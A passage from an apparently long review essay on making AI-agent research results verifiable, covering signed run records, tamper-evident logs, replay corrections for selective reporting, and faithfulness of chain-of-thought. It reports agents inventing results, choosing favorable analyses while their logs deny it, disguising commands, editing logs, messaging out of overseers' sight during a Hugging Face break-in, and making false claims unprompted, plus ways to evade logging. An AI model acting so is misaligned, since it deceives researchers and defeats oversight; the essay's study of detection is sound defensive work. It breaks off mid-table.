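Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that conferences should require a signed record that a separate program makes during the experiment. They say current checks don't connect the numbers in a paper to a run. Volunteers who test an author's code learn that it can produce results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper. To show how little a table of results proves, they print two invented tables and ask which is real.

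"Experiment nonrepudiation" has been defined as having a record that ties the reported numbers to a particular computation and that the author cannot later alter or deny. A system must meet six requirements to provide it.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Passivity | The observing program does not change the experiment |
| Data blindness | The observing program never accesses the dataset |
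| Execution-binding | The numbers belong to one specific run, with hardware activity to match |
| Tamper-evidence | Changing any field invalidates the signature |
| Author-key separation | The author does not hold the signing key |
| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the record without trusting the author |

K-Veritas is their working implementation. The author types a short prefix before the usual command, and K-Veritas starts and monitors the experiment. It copies everything the program prints, picks out the metrics, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples processor, memory and graphics processor use. At the end, it computes one 64-character hash that covers the code, output, metrics, hardware readings and software environment.

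K-Veritas sends only this hash, not the results or the data, to a signing service, which signs it. The author receives a report and an archive of the source code. If the author later changes an accuracy figure in the report, the hash will no longer match the signature.

Strictly speaking, K-Veritas breaks the data-blindness rule when it hashes data files, because a program has to read a file to hash it. But the data stay on the author's machine, which is probably what matters to someone with confidential records.

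### Two published records

Record kv:2610.00028v1 covers a reproduction of llama2.c, a public program that trains a small language model. The run on October 8, 2026, lasted 2 hours and 23 minutes and ended with a validation loss of 1.1907, a measure of the model's prediction error on text held back from training. The graphics processor peaked at 99% use, and none of the 66 tracked files changed during the run. The program used 8,580 seconds of processor time, exactly the length of the run, which is consistent with keeping one processor core busy throughout. The first line of output gave the random seed, so the author had chosen it before that run produced any results.

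Another record, kv:2610.00041v1, is much less informative. The run lasted 1.8 seconds and shows no measurable processor use. K-Veritas took eight hardware readings and marked them as too few to judge. A one-line program that printed the reported result, 0.542398, could leave much the same hardware trace, so a reader would have to inspect the source code to tell the difference. Keita and Homan chose this record to show that their tool reports its own limits.

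The hardware readings are hard to interpret even for longer runs. K-Veritas is supposed to take one reading per second, but the llama2.c record has 7,200 readings for 8,580 seconds, and the record of a run lasting just over five minutes has 3,136. Keita and Homan don't explain either mismatch. K-Veritas also calculates a "coherence" score that measures whether the readings rise and fall together, as they should if they come from one computation. It rated scores of 0.50 and 0.36 as coherent, but Keita and Homan give no error rate for this test.

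When Keita and Homan wrote, the public registry held 43 records from fields including robotics, databases and cryptography. These records are evidence that the design works, but nobody has run a trial of whether requiring them reduces falsification. Keita and Homan also don't report asking anyone to try to fool the tool.

### Counting every run

Signing each run does not prevent post-hoc selection, since an author could sign twenty runs and submit the report on the best one. K-Veritas therefore notifies the signing service whenever a run ends, even if it fails or the author interrupts it. The final report gives the total number of runs and the number the author kept.

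Reporting the number of runs would have exposed the agent in the first section that tested 20 changes and published one. Its report would have shown 20 runs with one kept, so a reader could have corrected the significance threshold for the number of tests. The reader would also have known to ask about the other 19 tests, though the count wouldn't show their results.

A high count doesn't prove selection, because a careful researcher may start a program a dozen times to fix bugs before getting a usable result. Authors would have to explain their discarded runs, which takes more effort than typing a prefix.

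A low count doesn't prove that the author ran few experiments, because K-Veritas counts how many times the author launches a command, and one command can start many experiments. The llama2.c record, for example, counts one launch of a script that both trained the model and measured its speed. A script that trained twenty models and printed the best score would also count as one launch, although a reader might notice this in the code.

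It is also unclear whether the count covers the whole project or only one session. The 1.8-second record is one of 22 reports for the same research paper, and it lists a single run. If every report counts only its own session, an author could open a new session for each attempt and submit one that shows "one run, one kept". Readers might be able to add up an author's sessions from K-Veritas's public ledger of who signed what, but a total for the whole project would be much easier to use.

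K-Veritas notifies the service only when a run ends, so an author who expects a bad result might be able to disconnect the machine before then. If K-Veritas also reported the start of each run, the service would have a record of any run that began and never finished.

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes listing the expected runs before the work begins. If the approved plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final record must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run, so an author can't hide a failure by replacing it with a success. K-Veritas could supply the number of runs that happened, to compare with the number in the plan.

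Missing items are hard to spot without a list of what the plan required. Waks and Glocker prepared eight study packages, each with one planted fault, and showed them to 18 AI judges. At least 16 judges flagged each of the six faults that left a visible contradiction, such as unequal computing budgets for two methods under comparison. But only one judge noticed that a required results file was missing, and only two noticed that a description of how the data had been divided was missing. A simple program that had the approved plans caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms on the eight sound versions. The comparison was uneven because the program also had a rule written for each fault. Still, a judge could plausibly overlook a missing file without knowing that the plan required one.

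### Logging an action before it takes effect

K-Veritas can also record an agent's whole session. At the start, the signing service signs an opening entry that lists the kinds of action the log must include, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. A piece of software between the agent and its tools then writes an entry for each of these actions before allowing it to go ahead. Each entry *e* gets a link, computed as

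link*ⱼ* = Hash(*eⱼ* joined to link*ⱼ₋₁*).

When the session closes, the service signs the final link. Anyone can later recompute the links and find the first entry that doesn't fit.

In Keita and Homan's design, an agent must go through logging software to launch another experiment. The software writes each entry before the action, because otherwise a crash or a deliberate interruption could leave an action with no record. Keita and Homan also reject the simpler approach of telling the agent to keep its own log, because it could act and skip the entry. Their design works only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools.

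Each entry also records which agent acted. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, subagents sometimes invented results that the main agents had to catch. Such a log would show which subagent reported a number and which commands it had run beforehand.

A log entry written before an action can't include the action's result, so the logger has to add it later. If the session breaks off in between, the log may show a command without a result.

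A more serious problem is that the service in the published construction signs only the opening entry and the final link. Until the session closes, someone who controls the machine could rebuild the chain, as the operator did with the three entries above, and then ask for the final signature. They would have plenty of time to do this if the agent worked for six days, like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Sending the latest link to the service every few minutes would reduce the risk considerably.

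### Independent witnesses and public anchors

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested logs that were false from the start. The program that carries out an agent's tool calls, called the harness, usually also writes the agent's log. They made one harness leave a model reply out of the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check as intact, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

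Dai and colleagues then used a second log that the harness could not edit. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 planted alterations and reported no invented or altered entries in 84 clean logs.

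It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had omitted some of the model's tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. Those logs looked complete, and signing them would only have certified the incomplete version.

The operator still controls the second log, but the company that provides the model may have its own copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's records of 708 model calls, and all matched the second log exactly. An author who uses a commercial model may therefore already have an outside record of part of the work. This record is less independent when the provider's own staff write the paper, and it doesn't cover experiments that run on the author's machine without calling the model.

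Agent Flight Recorder uses a public anchor instead of a witness. It groups the agent's actions into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a blockchain. With batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A public anchor can expose an owner who keeps two histories and shows each to a different person. In the researchers' tests, the anchored version detected this every time, while a hash chain alone never did, because each history was internally consistent.

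A journal probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree in advance on whom to trust, and a journal can specify this in its submission rules. They do not try to guarantee that every action reaches the log.

Judging whether a log is complete requires knowing what it was supposed to contain. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and tool call, but only about 65% of the evidence the test scenarios required, because it didn't yet capture some types of event. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes that, before the system acts, operators publish a signed list of what they will record and which channels they know they will miss. An investigator could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

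### Determined cheats, cost and central power

Keita and Homan accept that determined cheats will find ways around K-Veritas. The owner of a computer can modify its operating system to report false hardware readings, and an ordinary program running on that system can't prevent this. They plan to add hardware-backed attestation next, in which the computer's hardware helps to authenticate the run. They mainly argue that K-Veritas makes cheating harder, because an author who can now invent a result with a text editor would have to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system.

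This is a good answer to made-up results but a less convincing one to post-hoc selection, because people who pick their best result have run real computations. They could do their trial runs on a second computer without K-Veritas, then repeat the best one from the same random seed with K-Veritas running, and the report would show only one run. This requires no technical skill and just one extra run. The signing service could make it harder by issuing a new random seed at the start of each official run, at least where the result depends on the seed.

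Keita and Homan also underestimate how easily someone might fake the computation. A script could train a throwaway model to keep the graphics processor busy, then print a number chosen in advance. They reply that this takes most of the work of real research, but finding a method that works is often harder than paying for the electricity. The archived source code is probably a better defense, since a reader could find the trick there. However, authors can withhold some files and publish only their hashes, so a journal would need to insist on seeing any file that affects the result.

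The signature also doesn't make an experiment worth doing. The first limitation Keita and Homan list is that a poorly controlled experiment is still poor when its numbers are verified. A system that tests its method only on easy benchmarks would get a valid signature, as would an author whose paper gives a misleading account of an accurate log.

Keita and Homan say that adding a prefix to a command takes about as much effort as adding a logging library. That seems right for authors. Recording probably adds little computing time too, since Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds only about 48 microseconds to a typical action. Conferences would have to do more, because they would need lasting storage, secure keys and people to investigate mismatches. Keita and Homan say that the cost of not checking results is far greater, but they don't estimate either cost.

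One proposal would let companies with confidential hardware submit a minimal record of final metrics, times, software versions and random seeds. The record would not include the number of runs, so the companies that can afford to try the most versions of an experiment could submit records that reveal the least about how they selected their results.

Keita and Homan call the centralization of power a serious objection. If one service signs every result, whoever runs it has considerable influence over what counts as legitimate science, and anyone who steals its key can certify anything. They want an independent nonprofit to maintain a public standard that several services can implement. They also say the signature should only inform reviewers, so a conference could still accept a paper without one.

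That last assurance conflicts with their own plan. They want conferences, within three to eight years, to require a signed record for every empirical paper and to reject or further scrutinize papers without one. A service that broke down or refused to sign could then keep a researcher out of a conference. Their plan requires several independent services to exist before that stage, which would reduce the danger.

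However, several services would make runs harder to count. An author could divide twenty attempts among five services and submit a report from just one, showing only four. To prevent this, the services would have to share their counts and agree on who each author is, and Keita and Homan don't explain how.

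## Replaying an agent to measure its selection of results

Readers can't judge how much to discount an agent's result from the number of runs alone, even if the count is perfect. An agent may run thirty analyses and report the one it would have reported anyway, or run only one and stop because the result is significant. To distinguish these cases, readers need to know what the agent would have done with different data. They mostly have to guess this for a human researcher, but anyone with the same model, prompt and files can restart an agent on new data and see what it chooses.

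To correct p-values, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many random portions of the data and check whether it picks a given analysis more often when that analysis gives a good result.

### The selection multiplier

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of *u*. The selection multiplier, written λ, is

λ(*u*) = P(agent chooses this analysis, given that its p-value is *u* or lower) / P(agent chooses this analysis).

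Both probabilities refer to hypothetical repetitions of the study in which there is no effect. If the agent ignores results when choosing analyses, the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1. If it favors analyses that give favorable results, the multiplier is above 1.

When there is no effect and the analysis is fixed in advance, the p-value will be *u* or lower with probability *u*. But readers see this p-value only if the agent chose the analysis, so they need the probability among the cases where it did. Bayes' rule gives

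P(p ≤ *u*, given chosen) = P(p ≤ *u*) × P(chosen, given p ≤ *u*) / P(chosen) = *u* × λ(*u*).

The corrected p-value is therefore the reported one times the multiplier.

The agent in the first section tested twenty useless changes and published the one with p = 0.03. If it always reports the lowest of twenty independent p-values, it chooses any given change 5% of the time overall, but about 76% of the time when that change has a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The multiplier is the ratio of these two rates, about 15, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to a corrected 0.46. This is also the chance that at least one of twenty useless changes has a p-value of 0.03 or lower, so the replays can account for the tests the paper left out.

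With a smaller multiplier of 2.42, p = 0.03 would become about 0.07. But readers can't apply one result's multiplier to another, because the multiplier depends on both the reported p-value and the agent.

### How the replay works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent finishes its work and saves a program that runs only the test it chose.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data, run the program on each, and separate those with a p-value at or below the reported one (the favorable subsamples) from the rest.
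3. They restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples from each group.
4. Each restarted agent describes the statistical model and hypothesis it chose, then judges whether they match the original ones.
5. The researchers calculate the multiplier from the share of matches in each group.

Sorting the subsamples first saves a lot of money because running the saved program costs almost nothing. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the program took to run it.

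The subsamples have to look like real datasets. Statisticians often resample by drawing rows with replacement, but this duplicates some rows, and an agent might notice. In early trials, agents noticed that the size of the data didn't match the codebook and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so Gunsilius and colleagues changed the codebook to fit each subsample.

They also checked the procedure on agents that followed a known rule. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on immigration and support for social policy, and told it how to choose one. On the full data, each rule in the table leads to the same regression, with p = 0.026.

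| Rule | Chosen again, favorable subsamples | Chosen again, other subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the regression named in advance | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 1.38 | 0.035 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 14.31 | 0.366 |

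A paper could look the same under all three rules. Under the third, the agent needs to run only one regression on the full data, because the named regression turns out to be significant. An auditor who searched the log for discarded runs would find none, and would have to read the instruction to see the problem.

### Significant findings in data with no effects

For their main experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues invented a randomized trial of an employment program, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes at two follow-up dates. They generated 100 datasets in which the program had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They invited it to explore, but also told it to discuss the finding's exploratory nature and the alternatives it had considered.

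Four agents led with a significant result in 54% to 98% of their reports, compared with about 5% for a test chosen in advance.

These figures need careful interpretation because the prompt asked for a finding, and the many outcomes and subgroups made one easy to find. Also, 65% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's reports of significant findings opened with a statement that the finding failed, for instance because it did not survive a correction for multiple tests. The share was only 1% for GPT-6-Luna, which had the highest rate of significant findings.

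Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-6-Luna. With 640 replays per dataset, the number of significant results fell from 97 to 5 out of 99. They then tested it on data from three published experiments, on workplace wellness, financial information for mothers and ethical shopping, using a shuffled or invented treatment that could not have had any effect. The share of significant results fell from 97% to 5.9%. Both corrected rates are close to the intended 5%, but each test used only about 100 datasets, so the true rates could be twice as high.

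The method achieves this partly by treating results as not significant when there is too little information. In the invented trial, GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis again on 10% of favorable subsamples and only 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 datasets it never chose the analysis again, so the method had no estimate and treated the result as not significant. The corrected p-values were very imprecise, with 95% intervals that averaged 0.71 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the decisions based on them had a reasonable error rate.

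The corrected test also misses real effects. When the program truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment specified in advance was significant 79% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the corrected test. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. A researcher who knows which outcome matters is much better off preregistering it than letting an agent search and correcting afterwards. Running the agent's chosen analyses on new data would also help. On new datasets of the same size with the smaller effect, they were significant 68% of the time.

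### Two published studies

Gunsilius and colleagues then returned to the question of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the same international survey as Alizadeh and colleagues. They asked GPT-6-Luna to write a brief for a team that worked with pro-immigration groups and to lead with "the most compelling finding". The agent ran one regression for each of six survey questions. All six estimates were negative, which did not suit the team, and the agent chose the question about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The reported p-value was 0.0123.

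The agent's log described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays suggest otherwise. The agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). If there were no effect, only 1.23% of datasets would be favorable, so the multiplier is

0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 2.42.

The corrected p-value is 0.0123 × 2.42, or about 0.030, so the finding is still significant. An agent's written account of its motives is evidence, but this case shows why an auditor should also look at what the agent does.

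The other study was David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 comparison of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighboring Pennsylvania. When asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", GPT-6-Luna reported that the wage increase had added about three full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. The multiplier of 1.72 raises the corrected p-value to 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result fails the stricter test that Gunsilius and colleagues use.

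Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the same task. It usually declined to pick the most compelling result, and it chose its original analysis on about 90% of both favorable and other subsamples, for a multiplier of 1.00. It had looked at about 30 results in its original run, so a reader who only counted results would have penalized it heavily, even though its choice barely depended on them. The same model was less restrained in the invented trial, where it led with a significant result 74% of the time.

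The two corrected p-values are less reliable than the simulations suggest. The method's theory requires subsamples that are a small share of the data. They were 10% or less in the simulations but more than a third in the real studies (16 of 46 countries and 150 of 410 restaurants). The simulations therefore don't show how accurate the correction is for subsamples that large, which matters for a p-value as close to the threshold as 0.043.

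### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being asked, for example by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests (Bonferroni's method). In the invented trial, three of the four agents applied some correction to nearly all their significant findings, but they rarely reported it where a hurried reader would see it.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Of these, share with a correction anywhere | Share with the corrected p-value in the opening |
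|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 96% | 10% |

The p-value that the agents returned as their main result was never the corrected one.

The agents' Bonferroni correction would be inadequate even at the top of the report. Bonferroni's method works when the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might report. The agents counted only the tests they ran, and that number depended on what they found along the way. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the state labels and ran the agent 200 more times, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

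A valid list would have to include at least the 129 different analyses that the agent reported across its replays. Multiplying 0.027 by 129 gives far more than 1, so a full Bonferroni correction would leave no evidence for the finding. Gunsilius and colleagues' method gives 0.053, because it corrects only for how much the agent's choice of this analysis depended on the data.

The agents' corrections were also inconsistent. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis for 49 datasets with a real effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 effects, while a correction based on how often it selected the analysis kept 39. Whether a real effect survived could therefore depend on whether the agent happened to apply a correction in that run.

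### What a replay requires

To replay an agent, a journal would need the exact model version and settings, the tools, the original prompt, the data and any other files the agent could read. It would also have to run the replays before the model's provider withdrew the model. The number of replays may also be a burden, as the restaurant study took 3,000.

The agent must choose the analysis often enough for it to recur in the replays, which is unlikely with a prompt such as "find me something interesting". Its preference for good results must also be at least as strong on the subsamples as on the full data, or the correction will be too small. The preference can be weaker on the subsamples if the agent responded to a pattern that is visible in the full data but too faint in a subsample, and more replays won't fix this.

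The agent must also describe its analysis accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". It is a strong assumption, because the papers that Lee and colleagues examined often misdescribed their own code. In the restaurant study, a stronger model checked which replays matched the original, but it compared only the agents' descriptions, not their code.

Finally, the method requires that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. A researcher who reads the first report, rewrites the prompt and starts again has made a selection that a replay of the final prompt won't reproduce. In the worst case, the researcher finds the most favorable analysis in private and names it in the prompt. The agent will then choose it on every subsample, so the multiplier will be 1 and the p-value won't change. Secret trial runs create the same loophole in preregistration.

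A model's training data could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If the model has memorized which analysis of a famous dataset gave a significant result, it may choose that analysis regardless of what the subsample shows. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named Card and Krueger in 19% of its replays. When Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data, they got almost the same multiplier, 1.01. This is reassuring, although the model still named Card and Krueger in 11% of replays.

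The correction also applies only to the p-value, so it would not account for an agent changing its verdict without producing new estimates, as Claude Code did when Alizadeh and colleagues told it which answer to favor.

### Changing the analysis instead of the data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their "agentic bootstrap" gives agents different opinions, has each one fit 100 statistical models, and removes those that fail a methodological review. The remaining results show the range of answers that defensible analyses could have produced. A reported result then gets an "m-value", defined as

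The value *m* is twice the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, or twice the share with a result at or above it, whichever is smaller.

A low m-value means the result is unusual among the available analyses. For the immigration question, the method produced 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. Miao and colleagues compared them with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human results had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results.

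They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents analyze data differently, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. An unusual analysis can also be sound. For example, if most agents choose a poor measure of immigration, a researcher who chooses a better one may get a low m-value.

An agent can select a result for being favorable even when the result is not unusual. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding, which is unremarkable because many other analyses gave results at least as negative. Yet the agent was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when it gave a favorable result.

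The m-value also depends on the opinions in the prompts, because adding more extreme ones can widen the range of results. Newer agents may not respond to those opinions. In Gunsilius and colleagues' replication, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration views reported significant negative effects when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues had used. None did on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Gunsilius and colleagues have an interest in this result because they are promoting a rival method, but the difference between the models is very large.

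Miao and colleagues give a good reason to want such a test. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the agents' final analyses, even though agents with opposing views had reached opposing conclusions. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 analyses, and most of them found no major error in 31.

### Checking whether an agent finds signals in noise

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's answers on real data with its answers after every column has been shuffled independently, which removes the relationships between columns. The agent answers a yes-or-no question 100 times on each version of the data, using a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The runs also include small changes that shouldn't matter, such as hiding the column names or adding a sentence that predicts the answer.

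A "yes" has to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data must be significantly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data must overlap by less than 20%. Rewolinski and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets. A single run could have produced a "yes" on any of them, but a "yes" passed both checks on only five. It failed both on five others, mostly because the agent usually answered "no", which is not really a fault.

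The remaining dataset concerned class sizes in California schools. The average answer was 55.8, a mild "yes", but the answers overlapped by 28% with those on shuffled data, above the 20% limit. A dataset on mortgage approvals passed both checks with a lower average of 53.5 and an overlap of 10%. The 20% limit is a matter of judgment. The mortgage verdict did not stabilize until nearly all 100 runs were complete, so a few runs may not be enough for close cases.

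In some runs on shuffled data, the agent found a strong relationship because it misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. Asking for a confidence rating did not help much. A supervising agent's estimates of how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer correlated only weakly with the actual frequency (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

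These checks need only the agent's final answer, so they don't depend on an accurate description of its methods, but they don't produce a corrected p-value. For a randomized experiment, a journal could run a similar check by making twenty copies of the data, randomly shuffling the treatment labels in each, and running the agent on them. If the agent reported a significant effect in nineteen of the copies, the editor would have good reason to distrust its original p-value, but would need a replay or new data to find out whether the effect was real.

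## How a complete record can still mislead

A record can contain every entry its rules require and still give readers a false picture of an experiment. The cases in earlier sections show several ways this can happen, and an incident outside research adds to the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes what the agents did, based on about 1,300 transcripts.

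| Failure | Records it defeats | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Work happens outside the record | Notebooks, run logs, signed run counts | People: unlogged drug tests. Agents: a message board that OpenAI had not approved |
| Someone commits to a plan after a private look at the results | Preregistrations, time stamps | Only argued. People often register late, but this doesn't prove they had looked |
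| The plan is too vague to break | Preregistrations, plans in an agent's own folder | People: trials registered with outcomes such as "health outcomes". Agents: plans without a decision rule |
| The log is truthful but the process is rigged | Every kind, including signed logs | People: a laboratory that ran extra injections and deleted the bad ones. Agents: systems that chose experiments by their test scores |
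| The report departs from a truthful log | Any record that nobody compares with the paper | People: switched outcomes in medical trials. Agents: most of the 135 agent-written papers |
| The log is too long for anyone to read | Run logs, audit trails | Agents: the Hugging Face transcripts. People: unread audit trails, though length may not have been the reason |
| The experimenter can edit the record | Notebooks, Git histories, logs with no outside copy | People: analysts with administrator rights. Agents: faked entries in the Hugging Face transcripts |

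The lack of a documented case of a private look is weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful one leaves no trace. Thomas and colleagues searched for configurations that produced false results, and showed how easily a private look could work.

There is some evidence that agents edit records, but it is limited. METR found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries in which the agent had disguised what it was running, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents changed some activity logs they could reach, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. The investigators saw no alteration of the transcripts' source, although METR notes that a sufficiently successful one might leave no sign. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often research agents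 tamper with their logs.

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. A complete transcript of one agent would not include the work that other agents did on its behalf.

Signatures and outside copies mainly protect a record against later edits. K-Veritas's designers accept that determined cheats will get around it, and no signature can fix a vague plan. Some claims also can't be settled from a log alone. Even a perfect log of a material's synthesis could not show whether the material was new. According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, claims about novelty and yield from autonomous materials synthesis have needed correction or been disputed after the work was finished.

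### Finding the evidence in a long log

An auditor can miss a false claim even with all the evidence needed to catch it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from each of three AI research systems, altered half of them to make the results look better, and asked AI auditors to find the altered claims using the systems' logs. One of the systems was their own, also called DiscoveryAgent, which records each step with a report and a snapshot of any code.

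Each auditor received an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its flags that were right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's logs and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the altered claims.

The auditors did worse with the other two systems' logs, even where these contained the evidence. One report inflated a dataset's coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, but only three of six audits caught this, because the summary an auditor would naturally check only pointed to another file. Another report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues have an interest in showing that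 their own logs are the easiest to audit, but whichever system is best, these misses show that auditors can overlook evidence that a log contains.

Human reviewers struggled more in a study by Queen and colleagues, who gave eight of them an hour to find errors the team had inserted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code, which many journals would consider generous disclosure, found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The four who also had an audit agent and the full records found an average of 3.5. The study is tiny, and it doesn't separate the effect of the agent from that of the extra records.

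The Hugging Face transcripts were far longer, many of them running to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in model usage over six days. It found that the agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

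### Does written reasoning reveal intent?

Many run logs include the agent's written reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts or answers. If this text reliably gave the real reasons for each choice, an auditor could tell whether an agent dropped a run because it was faulty or because its result was disappointing.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should assume a model's written reasoning is faithful without further checks. It calls reasoning faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. If a model switches to the hinted answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause. In one study the paper reviews, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time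 and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, the correct option in a set of multiple-choice questions was always in the same position. Models often went on to pick that position even when it was wrong, and gave detailed explanations that never mentioned the position.

These models are old, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but can be "performative" when the model has already reached an answer and keeps writing. Imperfect reasoning can still be very useful to an auditor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at spotting misbehavior than looking only at its actions and outputs.

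An agent probably needs to write out its plan for a complicated experiment, but it can pick the most flattering of six results without writing down why. Its written reasoning may therefore be least reliable about why it chose a result, which matters most for falsification. In GPT-6-Luna's immigration study, for example, replays contradicted the log's account of why the agent chose its analysis. Much like a hint test, a replay changes one possible cause and measures whether the choice changes too.

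An AI agent can also raise a doubt in its reasoning and then explain it away. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated an office in which AI agents assigned work on behalf of employees. Two employees had confided that they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them. Their agents had to justify the assignments they preferred without revealing the secret. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 made false claims or presented a true but minor consideration as the real reason, although nobody had told them to deceive. In their reasoning, the agents frequently acknowledged evidence against a claim but still concluded that the claim was not false.

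Taraz and colleagues left intent out of their definition of deception because written reasoning is an unreliable guide to intent. They also note that this kind of rationalization makes it debatable whether the agent knew the claim was false. An auditor who found such a passage in a research log would have trouble calling the result either an honest error or a knowing falsification. Outsiders may not have the passage, since the companies behind the two closed models in the main study do not release the raw reasoning.

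The passage could still matter for the person who used the agent, because a finding of recklessness depends on what that person knew. A researcher who reads an agent's doubts about a number and publishes it anyway has learned of a risk. This gives researchers a reason not to open the log, since they can then say they did not know.

### The same data under two labels

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) shows why readers may not be able to tell bias from sound judgment even with a full log of one run. Yang gave four agents invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused a type of throat cancer. Yang described the exposure as drinking alcohol in some runs and as COVID-19 vaccination in others, but kept the numbers identical. All four agents rated alcohol as the more likely cause before seeing any data.

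In one dataset, the exposure really was harmful. The right analysis adjusted for people's characteristics before the exposure. A flawed analysis also adjusted for medical visits and medication after it, which made the harm look smaller. Yang then built a second dataset in which the exposure had no real effect, but the same flawed analysis made it look harmful. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent preferred the flawed analysis. Each figure is based on about 50 runs.

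| Agent | Real harm, labeled alcohol | Real harm, labeled vaccine | No effect, labeled alcohol | No effect, labeled vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
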